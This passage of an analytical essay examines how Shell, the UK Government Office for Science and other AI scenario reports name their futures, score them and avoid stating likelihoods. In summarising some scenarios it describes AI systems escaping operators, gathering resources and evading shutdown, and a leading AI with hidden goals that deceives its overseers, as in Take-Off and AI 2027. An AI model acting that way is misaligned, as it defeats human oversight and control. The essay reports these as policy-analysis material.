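Other parts of the material also influenced readers, probably more than the names did. In the text of Scramble, governments make "knee-jerk" decisions, and the Project Syndicate article compares that future to a desert rally in which many drivers crash. Jeremy Bentham, who led the scenario team, nevertheless reports at the end of the booklet that his team had met people with every combination of views on which scenario was preferable and which was more plausible. He gives no numbers, and these people may have been unusually thoughtful because they had discussed the material with Shell. But his report is some evidence that the names did not determine every reader's ranking. The foreword also stated Shell's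 preference outright, which made the slant of the names easier to notice.

Shell did not keep up the practice. When it later published the "Mountains" and "Oceans" scenarios, a company representative said in Elektor Magazine's *Collaboration is Shell's strategic answer to future volatility* that Shell preferred neither. An infographic for a later set, *The Energy Transformation Scenarios*, states that scenarios describe what could happen, not "what will happen, or what should happen".

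### Surge, Archipelagos and Horizon

Shell made artificial intelligence a central theme of *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios* (2025). It added a scenario called "Surge", in which AI raises productivity and sets off a long period of strong growth. In "Archipelagos", which dates from 2023, countries put national security first, and disputes over trade and borders slow the spread of technology. "Horizon" is the new name for Shell's path to net-zero carbon dioxide emissions by 2050.

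Shell's *The 2026 Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) keeps all three scenarios and revises Archipelagos. Shell classes Surge and Archipelagos as exploratory and Horizon as normative, with the Paris Agreement's 1.5°C warming limit as its target. Horizon's assumptions are technically possible but "not necessarily plausible".

In a blog post on the new edition, Shell (2026) gives most of the figures needed to compare the three:

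| | Surge | Horizon | Archipelagos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Exploratory | Normative | Exploratory |
| Economic growth | Highest of the three | 2.5–3% a year until 2030, then just below 2% until 2100 | Lowest, with an economy about 8% smaller than Horizon's in 2050 |
| Net-zero carbon dioxide | 2080 | 2050 | Between 2100 and 2150 |
| Warming in 2100 | 2°C | Well below 1.5°C, after a plateau of about 1.7°C | About 2.5°C |

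Sustainability Magazine's *Shell's Energy Security Scenarios* (2026) puts the world economy in 2060 at $315 trillion in Archipelagos and about $400 trillion in Surge, which is about 27 percent more.

Surge is the best case when judged by growth, and Horizon is the best when judged by warming. Archipelagos is the worst by either measure, so two people who care only about growth and warming could agree that it is the worst case, even if they disagree completely about how to trade one against the other.

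Other measures change the order again. Wood (2025) notes in *The 2025 Energy Security Scenarios*, a set of Shell slides, that inequality between countries at first widens in Surge and that the United States gains most. *Which Way Forward?*, an article in C3 News Magazine, an American conservative site about climate policy, accepts that Surge is the more unequal future but points out that countries in the global South also become richer in it than in the other two. A reader who wants poor countries to have higher incomes would rank Surge first, while one who wants a smaller gap between rich and poor might not. Horizon does badly on personal freedom because its governments, according to Sustainability Magazine, ban petrol cars despite public resistance and try to influence what people eat. A voter who wants closed borders and domestic industry could prefer Archipelagos.

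The growth figures also don't show who gains within a country. Wood's slides treat economic output as output per worker multiplied by the number of workers, and show AI raising output per worker while displacing some workers. If output per worker rose by 20 percent and employment fell by 5 percent, total output would rise by 14 percent (1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14). A scenario writer could truthfully report strong growth even though one worker in twenty had lost a job.

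Shell does not call any of the three scenarios a best case, but readers have labelled Surge optimistic. C3 News Magazine calls it the "most economically optimistic scenario", and the energy writer Nieboer (2025) titled his article *Surge of Optimism in Shell's Scenario*. Shell's own comments sometimes imply a judgement too. Its post on the 2025 edition describes higher growth as something many governments are striving for (Shell, 2025), and its 2026 post says that Archipelagos "offers a warning". A warning is about something to avoid, so Shell has evaluated a scenario that it classifies as exploratory.

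### Likelihood without probabilities

Shell states that its scenarios are not predictions, even of what will probably happen. Yet one of its key messages for 2026 is that net-zero emissions are "likely", with only the timing uncertain. The claim may be true, but the scenarios can't establish it. The world reaches net zero in all three, but that would make net zero likely only if the three together covered most of what could happen, and Shell doesn't say that they do.

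The 2025 edition shows the danger. Warming reached 2°C in Surge and about 2.2°C in Archipelagos, and Shell inferred that it was unlikely to exceed 2 to 2.5°C. Less than a year later, Shell revised Archipelagos in response to conflicts and trade tensions, and the scenario's warming by 2100 rose to 2.5°C, the top of that range. The climate modellers' High scenario reaches 3.3°C. Shell has no exploratory scenario that hot, and readers can't tell whether it left one out because it thinks such a future too unlikely or for some other reason.

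### The company's interests

In *Ghost in a Shell* (2020), the historian Jenny Andersson examines why Shell took up scenarios, concentrating on the period up to 1976. Andersson argues that multinationals felt a need to think ahead "in order to protect their interests" as global capitalism changed. Oil companies had to manage relations with producing territories and the expectations of Western consumers, including their worries about the environment. In Andersson's account, scenarios were partly a means of influencing the world they described.

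Wack's article supports her on this point. After the 1972 presentation, Shell's managers decided to advise the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, and the planners warned those governments about the coming disruption. Wack adds, with some regret, that his team hadn't yet learned how to change governments' picture of reality. The 2008 scenarios fit the argument too. The Project Syndicate article calls for governments to support capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground, and for companies to earn credits for doing so. Shell was already involved in such projects.

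A company's interest in the result doesn't make its scenario wrong. In Family A, Shell's planners told managers that they would lose oil concessions and work in a slow-growing industry. This was unwelcome news, and much of it came true. Jefferson (2022) reviews fifty years of the company's scenarios and traces ideas about moving to other energy sources back to 1971, including a turn to solar energy from 1974. That makes it harder to see the scenarios simply as a defence of oil, although a company can describe an energy transition and still prefer a slow one.

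Andersson's argument is most useful as a reason to look closely at words that seem technical. One of Shell's key messages for 2025 is that continued investment in oil and gas "is needed in all scenarios", because output from existing fields declines two to three times as fast as demand could fall. Suppose demand fell by 2 percent a year and output from existing fields by 5 percent. After ten years, demand would be 82 percent of today's level, but those fields would supply only 60 percent, leaving a gap for new investment to fill. "Needed" here means needed to meet the demand that Shell has assumed. Someone who thinks governments should restrict supply to push demand down would reject the word while accepting both rates of decline.

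### What "normative" settles

Calling Horizon normative lets readers know that Shell chose the temperature goal first, that the goal comes from the Paris Agreement, and that including the scenario doesn't mean Shell expects it. This warning is useful because many analysts now doubt that the goal can be reached. *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (Resources for the Future, 2026) calls limiting warming to 1.5°C "no longer plausible" and leaves out scenarios that do so. Horizon passes 1.5°C before falling back below it, which Resources for the Future considers technically possible.

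Calling Horizon "normative" doesn't mean that Shell wants it to happen. Shell can show how to reach the scenario's declared target of 1.5°C without recommending it. In that sense, publishing a normative scenario is consistent with Shell's statement that scenarios don't describe what should happen. In February 2026 Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, said that the company's aim was to be "a net zero business in a net zero world" and that it couldn't separate itself from what the world was doing, according to S&P Global's *Shell casts doubt on net zero 2050 commitment* (2026). Van der Veer had told his audience which future he preferred and how Shell would benefit from it, but Horizon has no such declared supporter.

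Some readers understand the term differently. C3 News Magazine takes "normative" to mean that Shell offers Horizon as a moral standard, and later calls Surge normative too, apparently because it finds that future attractive. Shell's post adds to the confusion by calling Horizon a "normative middle case". "Middle" refers to economic growth, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean the most probable or most moderate of the three scenarios.

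A single target also leaves many value judgements open. Horizon combines the 1.5°C target with a growing world economy. According to Sustainability Magazine, it also assumes the capture of more than seven billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2050, about 140 times the present amount. Another team could reach the same temperature with less growth and less carbon capture, or with deeper cuts in rich countries and higher emissions allowed in poor ones. Each version would benefit different groups, and the Paris temperature goal doesn't determine which one a modeller should choose. Shell's label identifies the goal but doesn't justify these other choices. It may also lead readers to assume that Surge and Archipelagos, which lack the label, contain no value judgements.

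## The UK government's AI scenarios for 2030

Unlike Shell, which writes scenarios for a company with fairly clear interests, the Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises the whole British government, and officials responsible for tax revenue, policing or hospitals may want different things from AI. GO-Science has published two sets of five scenarios for 2030. *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) is dated January 2024 but came out in April 2025, and the second set followed in June 2026. The scenario names became much less gloomy in the second set, but several of the futures they describe did not.

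### How officials arrived at five futures

For the first set, GO-Science consulted more than 70 experts from universities, industry and government. They listed 27 uncertain factors and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties": the capability of AI, access to it, its safety, how much people use it, and global cooperation. For each one, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes in 2030, which gives 32 possible combinations.

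The team then tested every outcome against every other and removed combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent. Ruling out one pair of outcomes removes eight combinations, because the other three axes can vary in 2³ = 8 ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and the experts voted to help choose five that were diverse and interesting. They weren't voting on likelihood, so a future left out of the set may be just as probable as one in it.

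The 2026 edition keeps the method but separates job losses from the use of AI, which makes six axes. Each scenario gets a score from 1 to 5 on each axis, where 1 and 5 are the limits of what GO-Science considers plausible for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. Six axes with five points each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, so any five scenarios leave out nearly all of them.

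### A set without good futures

The scenarios in the first edition are "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "AI Disappoints". Every title suggests trouble because GO-Science deliberately left out any scenario that was "largely benign or favourable". It wanted departments to test new policies against the scenarios, so it assumed the UK government would introduce none. Most of the experts thought policy would be needed to control the risks and secure the benefits.

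An official can't learn much by testing a policy in a world where that policy has already worked. But the assumption excludes only British policy, so the scenarios could have included a good future brought about by American, European or Chinese decisions. GO-Science itself warns against overstating the influence of any single government.

Someone who saw only the five titles could easily conclude that British officials expected AI to go badly. GO-Science tries to prevent this by stating several times that better futures are plausible, and it describes one with higher productivity, more personal public services and faster medical research. It also says it is "implausible" to imagine the government doing nothing before 2030. All five scenarios assume such inaction, so GO-Science regards their shared premise as unlikely to hold. At most, each scenario has a reasonable probability *given* no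 new British policy, which is different from p(*s*). A newspaper that repeated the stories without this condition would be presenting warnings about inaction as forecasts.

### Who is disappointed when AI disappoints?

In "AI Disappoints", progress is slower than many people expected. Investors lose money in an "AI bust" that causes a brief financial crisis, and then turn to fusion energy and quantum computing. Many AI researchers despair, because they think more money would fix the remaining problems. Officials who were counting on AI to raise productivity have to find another way to do it.

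Other people do rather well. Most jobs are unaffected, criminals misuse AI less than in the other scenarios, and safety researchers have time to make several breakthroughs. A quantum computing company would welcome this outcome, the translator who hoped AI progress would stall would be relieved, and someone who expected nothing from AI would not be disappointed. "Disappoints" is a thick term of the kind Bernard Williams described, because it describes slow progress and also implies that the reader wanted fast progress.

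GO-Science commissioned the research company Thinks to discuss the scenarios with 32 members of the public, chosen for a mix of backgrounds and opinions about AI, in three locations. Each person attended two workshops. In the first, held face to face, participants discussed the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints such as regulation, then considered each scenario's opportunities, risks and plausibility before returning to their priorities. In the second, held online, they reviewed the researchers' analysis and discussed who should do what about the risks.

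Participants preferred the "AI Disappoints" scenario. It did not frighten them, and one explained, "This is more 'society is still here, and jobs are still here'." The main risk they saw was wasted money, which some were happy to accept. A few thought this future would be ideal.

They didn't find it especially plausible, however, so they weren't confusing what they wanted with what they expected. Some thought the scenario realistic because earlier technologies had failed to live up to the hype, while others expected society to keep pushing for the next big thing. They thought the job losses and public backlash in "AI Disrupts the Workforce" were inevitable. They found "Unpredictable Advanced AI" largely plausible, as well as frightening and chaotic. They considered the "Wild West" somewhat plausible if the government regulated badly, and disagreed about the "Knife's Edge".

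The exercise had 32 participants, too few to show what the British public thinks, and GO-Science acknowledges that it was smaller and quicker than it should have been. The scenarios also emphasised risks, though facilitators reminded participants throughout that this was a design choice, and participants had already expressed more concern than excitement before seeing any scenarios.

The participants' clearest message was that they wanted AI to be capable enough to bring real benefits, but never at the expense of safety. An official who used the report's safety scores to apply this would have misjudged which scenarios they preferred. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" has the highest possible score, 5, and "AI Disappoints" has 4, yet participants preferred "AI Disappoints". The score mostly reflects whether AI systems behave as their operators expect, so a system that reliably puts people out of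 work can still get the highest score.

### Softer names for some harsher futures

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) renamed its AI scenarios in 2026. The table pairs each old scenario with the new one that GO-Science considers most similar, and gives the scores for safety, an axis now called "security".

| 2025 edition | Safety | 2026 edition | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 4 | Slow Burn | 4 |
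| AI "Wild West" | 2 | Open Frontier | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 5 | Transformation Economy | 4 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 4 | Take-Off | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 1 | Merged into Take-Off | 1 |
| None | – | Augmented Growth | 5 |

"Wild West" and "Open Frontier" evoke the same period of American history, but the first suggests lawlessness and the second opportunity. ("Frontier" is also the industry's word for the most capable AI.) GO-Science says it wanted to show more of the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The security score is still 2, though. In Open Frontier, criminals and hostile states launch frequent AI-enabled cyberattacks, and AI systems occasionally escape their operators, gather resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

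The other new names also sound more positive than the scenarios they describe. In Transformation Economy, unemployment reaches the level of a recession and only half of the people whom AI replaces find new work. They spend less, which cancels almost all of the expected economic growth. The older title, "AI Disrupts the Workforce", at least made clear that workers would be hurt. In Take-Off, the leading AI system has hidden goals, deceives the people who oversee it and controls critical systems. The older title, "Knife's Edge", suggested that the outcome could be good or bad. "Take-off" is standard jargon for a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities, but readers who don't know this may think of an aeroplane taking off, which sounds positive.

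"Slow Burn" is a better label than "AI Disappoints" because it describes a pace without assuming what anyone hoped for. But it suggests that AI will eventually have a large impact, which is only one possibility in the scenario's outlook for 2040. The outlook also allows that AI's economic legacy could stay as modest as that of computers in the 1990s.

GO-Science's reason for the change is less careful than the new name. It writes that AI is "unlikely to conclusively disappoint", which is a mixed claim, since nobody can estimate the probability of disappointment without deciding whose hopes count. It is also a claim about likelihood, although the likelihood of the scenarios is outside the report's scope.

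Augmented Growth is the only entirely new scenario, and GO-Science added it to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. In it, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks. The economy booms, unemployment is stable and wages grow as they did in the early 2000s. Some skilled jobs become more interesting, but less skilled ones become more demanding and less rewarding, and many workers can no longer do their jobs when the AI fails. Still, this scenario is far closer to a good future than any in the first edition.

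This scenario also fits poorly with the rule that the British government does nothing new. AI is mostly safe in it because allied countries, including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which Britain belongs, have agreed on shared standards. The most favourable future in the set therefore seems to depend on British policy, which gives some support to the experts who had said that good outcomes would need government action.

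### When few job losses count as "weak"

GO-Science presents the 2026 scores as radar charts. Each has six axes running outwards from the centre, one per uncertainty, and a line joins the scores to form a shaded shape. A large shape looks like a good result, as it would in a comparison of cars or footballers. That reading is reasonable for security, where 5 means that AI systems stay under control, but most people would reject it for labour displacement, where 5 means that AI replaces large numbers of workers.

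The web edition includes text descriptions of the charts, which are especially useful to people who can't see them. The description of Slow Burn calls it "weak in Capability, Adoption and especially Displacement". Augmented Growth has "comparatively lower performance in Displacement", while Transformation Economy has "strong scores in Security and Displacement". "Weak" and "strong" were probably just meant to convey low and high numbers, but they also rank the futures, so a blind reader would be told that a future performs badly if few people lose their jobs.

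A little arithmetic shows how much the direction of one axis matters. GO-Science doesn't add up the scores, and nobody should treat a point of security as equal in value to a point of adoption. A total is only a rough measure of how impressive each chart looks. In the order capability, distribution, security, adoption, displacement and cooperation, the totals for three of the scenarios are:

- Slow Burn: 1 + 3 + 4 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 13
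- Transformation Economy: 3 + 1 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 18
- Take-Off: 5 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 5 + 1 = 18

Subtracting the displacement score from 6 makes a high score mean few job losses. Slow Burn's score changes from 1 to 5, Transformation Economy's from 4 to 2 and Take-Off's from 5 to 1. Their totals are now 17, 16 and 14, which moves Slow Burn from last of the three to first without any change to the events in the scenarios.

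People could also disagree about which direction is better for capability and adoption. Someone who fears powerful AI might prefer both to be low. The last column of the table reverses these two axes as well as displacement.

| Scenario | Scores as published | Displacement reversed | Displacement, capability and adoption reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 13 | 17 | 25 |
| Open Frontier | 16 | 16 | 20 |
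| Augmented Growth | 22 | 24 | 22 |
| Transformation Economy | 18 | 16 | 12 |
| Take-Off | 18 | 14 | 8 |

Augmented Growth scores well in every column, which suggests that people with different priorities could accept it. The order of the other scenarios depends heavily on the evaluator. The exact totals are also uncertain, because an annex to the report gives Slow Burn a 2 for distribution while the main text gives it a 3. With a 2, Slow Burn would tie with Transformation Economy rather than beat it once the displacement score was reversed.

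The distribution axis is contestable too. A high score means that many companies compete and that the public can use the best systems. The GO-Science team had already noted in the first edition that people disagree about what is most favourable on open access, the pace of change and who benefits. One workshop participant said it was "too much" for everyone to be able to use the freely available systems in "Unpredictable Advanced AI".

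Readers also respond to the area of a shape, which exaggerates differences. On a six-axis radar chart, the area is proportional to the sum of the products of neighbouring scores. If the axes follow the order in the text descriptions, this sum is 26 for Slow Burn and 54 for Transformation Economy. The second shape is about twice as large, although its total score is only 38 percent higher. The area also depends on the order of the axes. Placing Take-Off's three highest scores side by side could raise its sum from 46 to 61, which would enlarge the shape by a third without changing any score.

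### The case for leaving out likelihood

The Government Office for Science gives a principled reason for not estimating likelihoods. It distinguishes risk from deep uncertainty, in which people don't know the outcomes or even the range of possibilities, and argues that more data and calculation can't remove deep uncertainty. Its methods guide, *The Futures Toolkit*, adds that forecasting models assume a fixed view of how a system works, so they become less reliable over longer periods as the world changes. Because the scenarios overlap, percentages adding up to 100 would also misdescribe them.

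These are good arguments against false precision, but a department may still need a rough estimate. Suppose a retraining programme would bring a net benefit of £400 million if AI displaced workers on a large scale and would waste £100 million if it didn't. On average the programme is worth having if the chance of large-scale displacement is above 20 percent, because 0.2 × 400 = 0.8 × 100. Testing it against the five scenarios would show that it succeeds in Transformation Economy and fails in Slow Burn. An official would learn which facts matter, but would still need a rough idea of whether the chance is above 20 percent.

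Without an estimate of how likely each scenario is, readers will look for hints, and the report contains several. One of its key findings is that a few large companies will probably continue to dominate the most advanced AI. In Open Frontier, many companies and countries compete at that level, so GO-Science must consider at least that part of the scenario unlikely. The report also describes Slow Burn's level of adoption as the lowest plausible for 2030, which suggests that higher levels are more probable. These judgements are useful, but readers have to find them in different chapters and work out what they imply for each scenario.

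Readers can also mistake the scenarios' axes for a likelihood scale. The axes in the new set run from low to high capability, security and so on, and neither end is necessarily harder to predict. But Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) describes them as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome.

GO-Science handles desirability better by asking officials which scenario is "best" for the UK or for the objective they are responsible for, and why, instead of naming a best case itself. It then asks whether people elsewhere would prefer a different future. An official responsible for economic growth might choose Take-Off, in which growth matches the post-war boom, while a colleague responsible for employment might object that unemployment is above recession levels. Readers have to say whose point of view they are judging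 from before they rank the scenarios. Asking what is best for the UK does assume that there is one answer for the whole country, which the two officials would probably dispute.

### Slow Burn and the mathematics of 2026

A set of scenarios can be wrong about what is plausible even if it gives no probabilities. Slow Burn has the lowest capability score, so it represents the least that GO-Science thinks AI might be able to do in 2030. In it, AI systems outperform experts in software engineering and some other fields where a computer can check the answer, but "remain limited at producing novel insights". They support scientific advances but can't drive breakthroughs on their own.

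Less than six months after publication, AI had passed this limit in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In December an internal Anthropic model found a counterexample that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras,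 December 2026). Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and proof-checking software accepted a formal version.

Some of Slow Burn's limits may survive. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until Claude pulled ahead near the end, which partly fits the claim that skilled people will remain better at setting goals. Mathematics is also unusually easy to check, and GO-Science had warned that progress there might not carry over to tasks such as designing experiments. AI could still prove great theorems while companies hesitate to use it and the economy barely changes. But a limit on novel insight in 2030 is no longer plausible for mathematics. Progress in Slow Burn slows only after 2028, so AI systems would have to lose an ability they had in 2026. The lower end of the capability axis needs to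 move up, at least for mathematics.

The minimum for 2030 had already moved once. In the first edition's "AI Disappoints" scenario, systems in 2030 still struggle with complex reasoning and with producing high-quality video. By June 2026, GO-Science described systems that reason through multi-step problems and complete software tasks lasting hours. The first edition therefore set the minimum too low in general, and the second set it too low for mathematics. The experts may have underestimated AI, or they may have deliberately included a slow future they thought improbable. Nobody can now tell which, because neither edition recorded how likely they thought that future was.

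## How other AI scenario reports name their futures

Most other writers on the future of AI also describe several futures without saying how likely each one is. They name these futures after things such as how fast AI improves, what it does to the economy or how well everything turns out.

### What the names describe

The plainest names describe the speed of AI progress or adoption. In the scenarios in the OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a standing panel of experts about "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), a note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares slower and faster adoption of AI.

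Other names describe economic results. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, models "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" change. Oxford Economics' *The economic impact of AI* presents a central case alongside "Breakthrough", "Disruption" and "Disappointment". In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a single story called *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

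The remaining names refer to decisions, kinds of technology or verdicts. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) branches into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, with largely the same team, followed it with *AI 2040*, a scenario they call "Plan A". The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) names a path for AI and two endings. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak (2023) sorted the possibilities into *Five Worlds of AI*, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) summed up their view in the title *AI as Normal Technology*. AI Impacts, a research group, asks AI researchers how likely the outcome is to be "extremely good" or "extremely bad" instead of writing a scenario.

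| Report | Names | What the names describe | Stated probability | Stated evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbs and colleagues | Progress Stalls, Slows, Continues, Accelerates | Speed of progress | None | None |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Slow, moderate, rapid | Speed of progress | 28%, 49%, 23% | None |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | Baseline, runaway diffusion | Speed of adoption | None | None |
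| Korinek and colleagues | Modest, substantial, extreme change | Size of the economic effect | None | None |
| Oxford Economics | Breakthrough, Disruption, Disappointment | Economic result | None | Financial markets, for Disappointment only |
| Citrini Research | Global Intelligence Crisis | Economic result | None | None |
| CFG | Five paths with two endings each | Path of AI, then social result | None | None |
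| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Race, Slowdown | A decision | None for either ending | None |
| AI Futures Project | Plan A | A recommendation | 5–20% | The authors |
| Aaronson and Barak | AI-Fizzle, Futurama, AI-Dystopia, Singularia, Paperclipalypse | Size of the change, then a verdict | None | None |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Normal technology | Kind of technology | None | None |
| AI Impacts | Extremely good to extremely bad | A verdict | Median of 5% for "extremely bad" | Each respondent |

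### Speed and size

Names based on speed depend on a starting point. Hobbs and colleagues use "Progress Stalls" to mean a plateau near the abilities AI had in October 2025. AI has improved since then, so a stall that began now would leave us with more capable systems than their scenario describes.

Labels about speed also depend on what the speed is compared with. In the OECD's "Progress Slows", AI systems in 2030 are useful assistants that still need people to define their tasks and review important decisions. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in April 2028. "Slow" means slower than the recent trend in the first case and slower than an all-out race in the second. A reader who saw only the names could easily think the two futures were alike.

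In their IMF note, Barhoumi and colleagues write that there is no single "baseline" AI future that policymakers can assume, yet they give that name to one of the two scenarios that about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff discussed in December 2025. In the "baseline" scenario, regulation, public resistance and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow the adoption of AI. Both scenarios assume that by the early 2030s AI will be able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks, so even the "baseline" would be a radical change from the present.

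The other scenario is called "runaway diffusion", which suggests a loss of control. Its economy grows faster than the baseline's, but job losses come sooner and a few AI companies gain more power. A finance minister worried about weak growth might prefer it to the baseline. The note's own diagram describes the two scenarios as slower and rapid diffusion, which would have been better names.

Korinek and colleagues name their scenarios for the size of the change without saying whether it is good or bad, which suits a model in which some people gain and others lose. By 2030 the economy is larger than it would be without AI by 1.6 percent in the modest scenario, 8.3 percent in the substantial one and 32 percent in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, wages in cognitive occupations, which include management and office work, are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI, while wages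 in all other occupations are 34 percent higher. An accountant and an electrician who cared only about their own pay would disagree about whether this was the best scenario or the worst.

In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Suppose the share would have stayed at 60 percent without AI, and call total income in that world 100. With AI, total income is 132. Workers receive 0.45 × 132 = 59.4 instead of 60, and owners of capital receive 0.55 × 132 = 72.6 instead of 40. Workers as a group are about 1 percent worse off, and owners of capital are about 82 percent better off. "Extreme growth" would have been an accurate name for this scenario, but "extreme change" is less likely to make a reader think that everyone shares in the growth.

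The paper gives no probabilities for its scenarios. It does report a survey of 10,980 American adults, whose median answers, fed into the model, gave results close to the substantial scenario. A reader looking for the most likely scenario may mistake this evidence of what the public expects for a forecast. "Extreme" also suggests something improbable, although Korinek and colleagues point out that AI's small effect on jobs so far is consistent both with effects that stay modest and with a much larger change that has only just begun.

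### When AI succeeds and the economy doesn't

Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, comes closest to saying whose expectations its label reflects. In its Disappointment scenario, adoption and productivity fall short of what financial markets have already priced in, whereas the British scenario "AI Disappoints" left readers to guess whose hopes it meant. An office worker who kept a job because adoption was slow, however, would have little reason to be disappointed.

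The names Breakthrough and Disruption are harder to defend as a pair. Oxford Economics assumes comparable productivity gains in both scenarios. In Breakthrough, labour markets are flexible enough to absorb the change, and in Disruption they are too rigid, which causes lasting unemployment. The names suggest that AI causes the good result in one and the bad result in the other, although the scenarios differ mainly in how labour markets work. "Flexible labour markets" and "rigid labour markets" would show a government what it could change, though a trade unionist might object that "rigid" is a loaded word for job protection.

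The names don't indicate the size of the effects either, since "breakthrough" in one report and "modest" in another describe roughly similar gains in growth. Oxford Economics puts the combined output of the G7 countries in 2060 at 8 percent higher in Breakthrough and 4 percent lower in Disappointment. Spread evenly from 2026 to 2060, an 8 percent gain adds only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth. In the "modest" scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI adds an average of almost 0.4 points a year between 2026 and 2030. The comparison is rough, because their figure is relative to a world without AI, while Oxford Economics appears to compare Breakthrough with a central case in which AI already raises productivity.

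Citrini's story separates two things people often mean by optimism about AI: that the technology will succeed and that the economy will benefit. In the preface, reproduced in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, Citrini asks what would follow if its bullishness about AI kept proving right and this was "actually bearish". (A bullish investor expects prices to rise, and a bearish one expects them to fall.) The story is written as a memo from June 2028. AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, who can no longer spend as much. US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen 38 percent, according to Fortune (2026).

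The technology works as its developers promised, so an engineer who forecast capable agents was right to be "optimistic" in the technical sense. An investor who bought a broad range of shares because of that forecast would have lost a lot of money. Shell's Surge scenario begins with similarly successful AI but leads to a long boom.

Whether success leads to a boom or a slump is mostly an empirical question. Citrini imagines a spiral "with no natural brake", as Fortune describes it, in which job losses reduce spending and lead to more job losses. Korinek and colleagues say that their model can't produce this feedback because it leaves out most effects of weak demand, so the 15 percent annual growth in their extreme scenario isn't evidence against Citrini's slump. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, argued against the slump, saying that Citrini had misunderstood both macroeconomics and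 how fast businesses adopt technology. That is a fair way to criticise a scenario, since a future that economic forces would prevent isn't plausible.

Citrini wrote that the memo was "a scenario, not a prediction", but some investors may have treated it as news. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market's dip that week might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Nobody can separate the memo's effect from everything else that moved prices. Investors could also have sold without believing the story if they expected others to sell.

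### A bright winter and decentralised mayhem

The Centre for Future Generations names its five main scenarios after events or structures: Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. The endings have more colourful names, including "Silicon blackmail" and "Licensed Utopia". Plateau leads to either "A bright winter" or "Decentralised mayhem". Giving one technical path two social results looks like a good way to separate what AI can do from how well society copes.

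The two endings share a story only until 2027, by which time AI companies are short of good data and investors are losing interest. FrontierAI, a fictional company, bets on a final training run with five times as much computing power as any public model has used. The new system is only slightly better in "A bright winter" but much better in "Decentralised mayhem", where a rival soon matches it with a model that anyone can download. Hackers then use versions of that model without safeguards to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments.

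The endings therefore differ in technology as well as in social outcome. A reader can't tell how much of the mayhem comes from stronger AI and how much from bad decisions, such as governments overlooking the breakthrough and most people ignoring warnings to improve their security. To separate the two, CFG would have needed an ending in which the training run succeeds and governments prepare for the consequences. The name "Plateau" also fits the second ending poorly, since AI advances greatly in it.

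"A bright winter" combines the points of view of investors and users. An "AI winter" is a period when funding for AI dries up, and in this ending investors lose out as AI shares crash and start-ups fold. The ending is "bright" for users, who by 2029 have cheap, widely available tools and have had time to adapt to them. "Decentralised mayhem" is less balanced because it reflects only the victims' point of view, although companies that sell closed AI systems for cyber defence gain a lucrative market. The adjective also implies that decentralisation is to blame.

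CFG started from nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations, and removed those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. One of the combinations it dropped was powerful open models without large-scale misuse. CFG's account of its method clearly explains that it did this because futures with misuse were more relevant to policy, "not because it is unlikely". But someone who reads only the stories will find no ending in which powerful open models turn out well, and may conclude that such an ending is improbable.

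CFG decided against giving likelihoods for its scenarios so that readers would take each one seriously. Yet one of its main conclusions is that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Like the British officials and Shell, it makes a claim about likelihood outside the scenarios but not about any individual scenario.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is closer to a forecast than most scenarios, and Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aimed for predictive accuracy. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and finds signs that its best system, Agent-4, is working against it. A committee of executives and officials must choose whether to carry on at nearly full speed or slow down. In one ending, the committee carries on and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the other, it votes 6 to 4 to slow down, and researchers manage to build superintelligence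 that people can control.

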